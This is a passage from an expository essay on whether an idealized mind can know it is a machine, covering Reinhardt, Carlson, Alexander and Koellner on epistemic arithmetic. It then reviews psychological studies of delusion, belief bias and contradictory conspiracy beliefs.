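Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. If I know my own program, I can construct a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". I could not do this with the operator K alone.

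The theorem applies only to knowledge about a particular program. In a lottery, I can know that some ticket will win without there being any ticket that I know will win. Cheng, following Reinhardt, distinguishes three claims in the same way:

| Claim | Consistent with epistemic arithmetic? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some program lists exactly what I know | Yes | Reinhardt |
| I know that some program lists exactly what I know | Yes | Carlson |
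| There is a particular program that I know lists exactly what I know | No | Reinhardt |

Reinhardt conjectured the result in the middle row, and Timothy Carlson published a proof in 2000. The proof divides knowledge into levels. According to *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013), it uses induction along the ordinals to just beyond ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's proof. Alexander gives a simpler proof of a weaker version, which assumes less about knowledge.

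An idealized mind can consistently know that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, provided it does not know which machine it is. This makes Benacerraf's suggestion precise. A mechanical search for the right program would not help, because no mechanical test can decide in general which programs list a given set of sentences.

### Machines that know their own code

Reinhardt's proof uses the mind's knowledge of its own factivity only in line 6. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives up that knowledge and constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is:

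1. For each number n, take the axioms of epistemic arithmetic without factivity. Add "I know exactly what program n lists", and let the machine know all these axioms.
2. A mechanical procedure turns n into a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms.
3. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, there is some n for which this new program lists the same sentences as program n itself.
4. For that n, let the machine know exactly the sentences on the list. The axioms are then all true of the machine, so everything it knows is true.

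The machine is accurate, but it does not know that it is. It cannot even know that it is consistent, because it meets Smullyan's conditions for a type 4 reasoner and knows an equivalence of the form D ↔ ¬KD. If such a reasoner knows that it is consistent, it is inconsistent.

Alexander's 2011 paper also describes a machine of the opposite kind, based on work by Carlson and Stewart Shapiro. This machine knows that whatever it knows is true, but it does not know its own program. Lucas wrote that a consistent machine cannot produce an assertion of its own consistency as true, but this machine does so in the sense that it lists the true sentence "I do not know that 0 = 1".

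It still cannot prove the sentence of arithmetic stating that its program never lists "0 = 1", because the second incompleteness theorem applies to it. But it does not recognize that program as its own, so it cannot infer one sentence from the other. The objection to Schwarz's argument relied on the same gap.

Alexander also reports a result about families of machines. Suppose the machines are ordered so that there is no endless descending chain. Each machine can then know the exact program of every machine below it, know that it and those machines are accurate, and know that it has some program. A machine that knows another's program and knows that the other is accurate can deduce that the other's Gödel sentence is true. Each machine can therefore beat every machine below it at Lucas's game, so winning the game does not show that the winner isn't a machine.

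### Koellner's analysis

Reinhardt also proved Gödel's disjunction in epistemic arithmetic extended with a truth predicate. This supports Gödel's description of the disjunction as a mathematically established fact, at least for an ideal mind that satisfies the axioms. The axioms do not imply the disjunct that the mind surpasses every machine, because they are consistent with some program listing everything the mind knows.

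Gödel thought a proof of that half might become possible once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. Penrose's argument from "I am F" needs such a concept. Epistemic arithmetic cannot attach K to a variable, so saying that F captures everything I know requires the word "true". Saying that F′ is sound then applies "true" to a sentence that already contains it, which the usual restrictions on the truth predicate forbid.

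Koellner therefore examined the argument in a system called DTK, which combines axioms for knowledge with a theory of truth by Solomon Feferman that lifts the restriction. Cheng summarizes the results, which Koellner published between 2016 and 2018:

- DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction.
- Penrose's argument does not go through in DTK.
- DTK neither proves nor refutes that the mind surpasses every machine, and it neither proves nor refutes that there are absolutely undecidable sentences of arithmetic.

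Koellner suggests that the two halves of the disjunction may themselves be absolutely undecidable, unless they are too vague to be true or false. This is not self-defeating if the second half covers only arithmetic, because neither half is itself a sentence of arithmetic.

His suggestion goes well beyond the theorems. Logicians have proposed many theories of unrestricted truth and do not agree on the best one, so Penrose's argument might fare differently under another. Koellner replies that no plausible principle in sight would settle the matter, but this is evidence about the principles people have thought of so far. Con(PA) is also independent of PA, and mathematicians settled it by accepting stronger axioms.

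## Sanity and the evidence of inconsistent belief in people

Lucas and his critics argued about whether people can know that they are consistent. Popular accounts often make the similar claim that nobody can establish their own sanity, because a formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The best-known version of this comparison is in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

Hofstadter asks how people could find out whether they are sane. They would have to judge their own logic with that same logic, and he remarks that the insane also have a "peculiarly consistent logic". He sees no answer, and writes that the problem reminds him of Gödel's second theorem, by which the only versions of formal number theory that assert their own consistency are inconsistent. But he introduces the passage by warning that such translations of Gödel's work into other fields are metaphors.

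Only the statement about number theory is a theorem, and even that depends on the derivability conditions. The rest of the comparison substitutes a person for the system, self-examination for proof, and sanity for consistency. Substituting sanity for consistency doesn't fit Hofstadter's own description, in which the insane are consistent. The conclusion doesn't carry over either, because deciding that one is sane is not a symptom of insanity.

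The difficulty of judging one's own logic was also known long before Gödel. In 1785 Thomas Reid made the same comparison as Smullyan, to a man who vouches for his own honesty, and thought it equally absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning is reliable.

A puzzle in Smullyan's *What Is the Name of This Book?* (1978) makes this difficulty precise. In his Transylvania, sane inhabitants believe all true statements and no false ones, while insane inhabitants believe all false statements and no true ones. A sane inhabitant believes "I am sane" because it is true of him, and an insane inhabitant believes it because it is false of him. It follows, without any arithmetic, that everyone in Transylvania believes they are sane, so the belief is no evidence either way.

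Insanity in this sense implies inconsistency, though no real person believes every falsehood. An insane Transylvanian believes both "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia, and the moon is square", because both are false, and these beliefs contradict each other. But he never believes a sentence together with its negation, because one of the two is always true.

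### Delusions without contradictions

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. This definition does not require a delusion to contradict the person's other beliefs.

In 1996 the psychologists Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead described a patient, JK, who believed that she was dead. When they asked, she said she could feel her heart beat and could feel hot or cold. They suggested that this was evidence that she was alive. JK replied that since she had these feelings even though she was dead, they clearly weren't evidence of being alive.

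JK reasoned correctly from her belief that she was dead. "I am dead", "I have feelings" and "only the living have feelings" are inconsistent, and she removed the inconsistency by rejecting the third, where most people would reject the first. Rejecting any one of them restores consistency, so someone who cares about consistency can end up defending a delusion. Omar, who promised the same Friday evening to two people, held inconsistent beliefs for several days but was sane.

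Some patients seem to reason strangely. The blog post *Schizophrenia and logic* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2014) mentions a patient who hated war and believed that he was Switzerland, as though sharing an attribute with something made him identical to it. This inference is invalid, but an invalid inference need not lead to a contradiction. The patient's beliefs would be contradictory if he also concluded that he was Costa Rica, which has no army, and still believed that Costa Rica and Switzerland were different countries. The post also praises work by Selesnick that derives such judgements from the logic behind quantum mechanics. The derivation is ingenious, but it doesn't show that any patient follows this logic.

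### Are people with schizophrenia more logical?

One experiment suggested that schizophrenia can improve logical reasoning. Owen, Cutting and David (2007), in *Are people with schizophrenia more logical than healthy volunteers?*, started from an old psychiatric idea that the illness damages common sense but preserves or even heightens theoretical reasoning. They gave 15 short arguments to 17 patients from London hospitals, all on antipsychotic medication, and to 19 healthy volunteers. The groups were similar in age, education and estimated IQ before the illness.

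In every argument logic conflicted with common sense. Eight arguments were valid but had absurd content, like this one (slightly reworded):

- Every building speaks loudly. No hospital speaks loudly. So no hospital is a building.

The other seven were invalid but had sensible content, like this one (also reworded):

- If the sun rises, it is in the east. It is in the east. So it rises.

Participants had to accept the first two sentences as true and then decide whether the third was true or false. The right-hand column below gives the score someone would get on average by tossing a coin.

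| Arguments | Number | Patients' mean score | Volunteers' mean score | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, absurd content | 8 | 6.24 | 5.05 | 4 |
| Invalid, sensible content | 7 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| All | 15 | 8.76 | 6.21 | 7.5 |

The patients did significantly better overall, in the statistical sense, but they scored barely above chance. Someone who always gave the opposite of the common-sense answer would have scored 15 without any reasoning. Owen and colleagues accept that the patients may have been worse at common sense and no better at logic. They found some evidence for this, since most of the difference came from the invalid arguments.

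The scoring of those arguments is also questionable. A volunteer who answered "true" to "The sun rises" lost a point because the sentence does not follow from the other two, even though it is true.

In later studies, patients scored lower than healthy people. Researchers in Copenhagen gave the same arguments to 38 patients and 38 healthy people, and added the two missing types, valid arguments with ordinary content and invalid ones with absurd content. The patients had lower average scores on all four types. On valid arguments with absurd content, where the London patients had done better than the volunteers, the Copenhagen patients got 54% right and the healthy group 80%. This was the only significant difference, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for intelligence and other cognitive tests. In *Exploring logical reasoning abilities in schizophrenia patients*,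 25 patients likewise scored below 26 healthy participants.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. *Logical reasoning* cites Mujica-Parodi and colleagues (2000), who argue that many studies in this field mix different kinds of patients, and that medication, poor motivation or active symptoms can lower scores for reasons unrelated to logic. So there is no good evidence that schizophrenia makes people more logical, and little that it damages their logic in particular. These tests also measure how people judge arguments about talking buildings, so a patient's score doesn't show whether his beliefs about his neighbours are consistent.

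### Believable conclusions

Gödel's theorems can't settle whether people's beliefs are consistent, because the theorems assume consistency. Hutton's calculation doesn't settle it either, because he counted the sets of beliefs people could have, not the ones they do have. The only way to find out is to study what people believe and how they reason.

*Belief bias*, a well-documented weakness in people's reasoning, is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic for this bias. Each student read four short passages in the style of newspaper articles. Students were to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

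Two of the arguments, without the surrounding text, were:

- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some cigarettes are not addictive.
- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first is valid, though few people believe its conclusion. The second has a conclusion that everybody believes, but it is invalid, because the premises would still be true if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes. The students accepted the arguments at these rates:

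| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, 22 of the 24 students accepted it whether or not the argument was valid. When it was unbelievable, validity made a large difference, so the students were not simply ignoring the logic. Evans and colleagues also recorded the students' explanations in all three of their experiments. Those who seemed to reason from the premises to the conclusion showed the least bias, though they still showed some.

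Later experiments have had similar results. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* describes the stronger bias on invalid arguments as well established and extensively studied. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

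This is good evidence that human belief is not closed under logical consequence, but not yet evidence that it is inconsistent. A student who accepted the second argument about cigarettes made a mistake but ended up with a true belief. A student who rejected the first had only supposed its premises for the exercise. If she had believed them, and also believed that all cigarettes are addictive, her beliefs would have been inconsistent.

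The two valid arguments each student saw also had the same form. Since 22 students accepted the believable one and only 11 the unbelievable one, at least 11 judged the two differently. A student's two verdicts contradict each other only if the student also believed that validity depends on form alone, which the instructions did not mention.

Belief bias helps to explain how inconsistencies survive. If people's beliefs imply something they find unbelievable, they have a good reason to re-examine those beliefs. But more than half of the students failed to see that an unbelievable conclusion followed, even when they were asked directly.

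### Dead and alive

The most famous evidence that people believe flat contradictions comes from surveys about conspiracy theories. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton asked 137 students at a British university to rate their agreement with various theories from 1 to 7. The more strongly students agreed that Princess Diana faked her death, the more strongly they tended to agree that business enemies of her companion Dodi Fayed and his father had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between belief that she faked her death and belief that a rogue group in the secret service killed her was 0.15, which was not quite statistically significant.

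The researchers considered whether some students agreed with every statement. This doesn't explain the results, because students who agreed with the murder theories tended to disagree with the questionnaire's statement that Diana's death was an accident.

In a second study, 102 students rated claims about Osama bin Laden a few weeks after the American government announced that its forces had killed him in a raid. Students who agreed more strongly that he was still alive also tended to agree more strongly that he was already dead before the raid (r = 0.21). The correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly each student suspected a cover-up. They concluded that distrust of the authorities makes any unofficial story more credible, including stories that contradict each other.

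The study's ratings don't establish that any of the students thought a man was both dead and alive. The average rating for the claim that Diana faked her death was 1.52 out of 7, so hardly any of them can have believed it. According to Reason's *This Just In*, the press could not resist the idea of someone who holds such contradictory beliefs, and the study became a staple of popular writing on conspiracy theories.

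A different problem with the bin Laden ratings is that they averaged each student's agreement with a claim with how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering the student found it. A detective with two suspects may find both theories plausible and worth considering without believing both. The researchers left out a question about how interesting the claims were because one can find two rival theories equally interesting without contradiction, but the same reason seems to apply to most of the questions they kept.

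Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, disputed the claim that conspiracy theorists believe contradictory theories. Then van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, pointed out that people who reject both theories also produce a positive correlation. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 100 people rate two theories from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

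| People | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who believe it was an accident | 1 | 1 |
| 10 who suspect murder | 4 | 2 |
| 10 who suspect a faked death | 2 | 4 |

Nobody in the table agrees with both theories. Yet the correlation between the two ratings across all 100 people is 0.52, because most people rate both theories low. Among the 20 who doubt the official account, the correlation is −1, so the more they believe one theory, the less they believe the other.

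Van Prooijen and colleagues therefore also asked people whether they believed the official account. Their four studies had 7,641 participants in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, who rated 28 pairs of rival theories. The correlation was positive for every pair when they included everyone. Combining the studies gave these averages:

| Participants | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
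| Those who believe the official account | 0.43 |
| Those who reject it | −0.13 |
| Those who reject it, for dead-or-alive pairs only | −0.25 |

If believing one theory made people more likely to believe its rival, the two beliefs should be positively correlated among people who reject the official account. On average, the correlation was negative. In the fourth study, the question about the official account came last, so it could not have influenced the other ratings, and none of the eight topics had a positive correlation in this group.

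The other studies had exceptions, the largest among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change. Their ratings of "it exists but humans do not cause it" and "it does not exist" correlated at 0.33. Some of them may have taken the second claim to mean that there is no man-made climate change, in which case they did not contradict themselves.

These averages and the earlier correlations describe groups, so they don't show whether any one person believes both theories, as a contradiction would require. A small proportion of the participants agreed with both theories in a pair, and some agreed with the official account as well as a conspiracy theory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, van Prooijen calls people who believe both theories "the exceptions, not the rule".

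### Finding someone who believes a contradiction

A study that looks for people with inconsistent beliefs has to count individuals who accept two incompatible claims. Such claims can be hard to find, because two claims that seem incompatible could both be true. For example, Princess Diana could have learned of an official plot to kill her and faked her death to escape it, so someone can consistently believe in both the plot and the faked death. Similarly, drug companies could be hiding a cure for one cancer and obstructing research on another.

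The study also has to separate belief from suspicion, for example by asking for probabilities. If two theories can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 100%, so someone who gives each theory 70% has made a mistake, while someone who gives each 40% is undecided between them. Either person might rate both theories 4 out of 5, so a rating scale could fail to distinguish them.

Careless answers matter a great deal when the belief is rare. Suppose that 16 of 800 participants click at random on a five-point scale. Each has a 40% chance of choosing 4 or 5 for any one claim, and so a 16% chance of choosing 4 or 5 for both of two contradictory claims. Two or three of the 16 will seem to believe that someone is both dead and alive.

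People may also hide what they believe. Smullyan retells a story in which doctors who were thinking of releasing a patient with schizophrenia gave him a lie-detector test. When they asked whether he was Napoleon, he said no, and the machine indicated that he was lying.

How far apart the questions are asked also matters. If Omar were asked at the office whether he was free on Friday, and asked again at home, his answers would contradict each other. If both questions were on the same page, he would probably notice the contradiction and correct himself before answering. Van Prooijen and colleagues presented the rival theories together, so their results are good evidence that few people accept a flat contradiction when they see both halves at once, but much weaker evidence about contradictions between beliefs that people rarely think about at the same time.

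A survey could go too far in the other direction by asking people whether at least one of their beliefs is false. Most would sensibly say yes, and their beliefs would then be jointly inconsistent, like the author's in the preface paradox. To find contradictions of Omar's kind, researchers would have to ask about two incompatible claims on separate occasions, close enough together that nothing relevant has changed, then show people both answers. Those who withdraw one answer had held inconsistent beliefs without noticing. Anyone who understands the conflict and sincerely insists on both answers believes a contradiction in the sense the headlines about bin Laden suggested.
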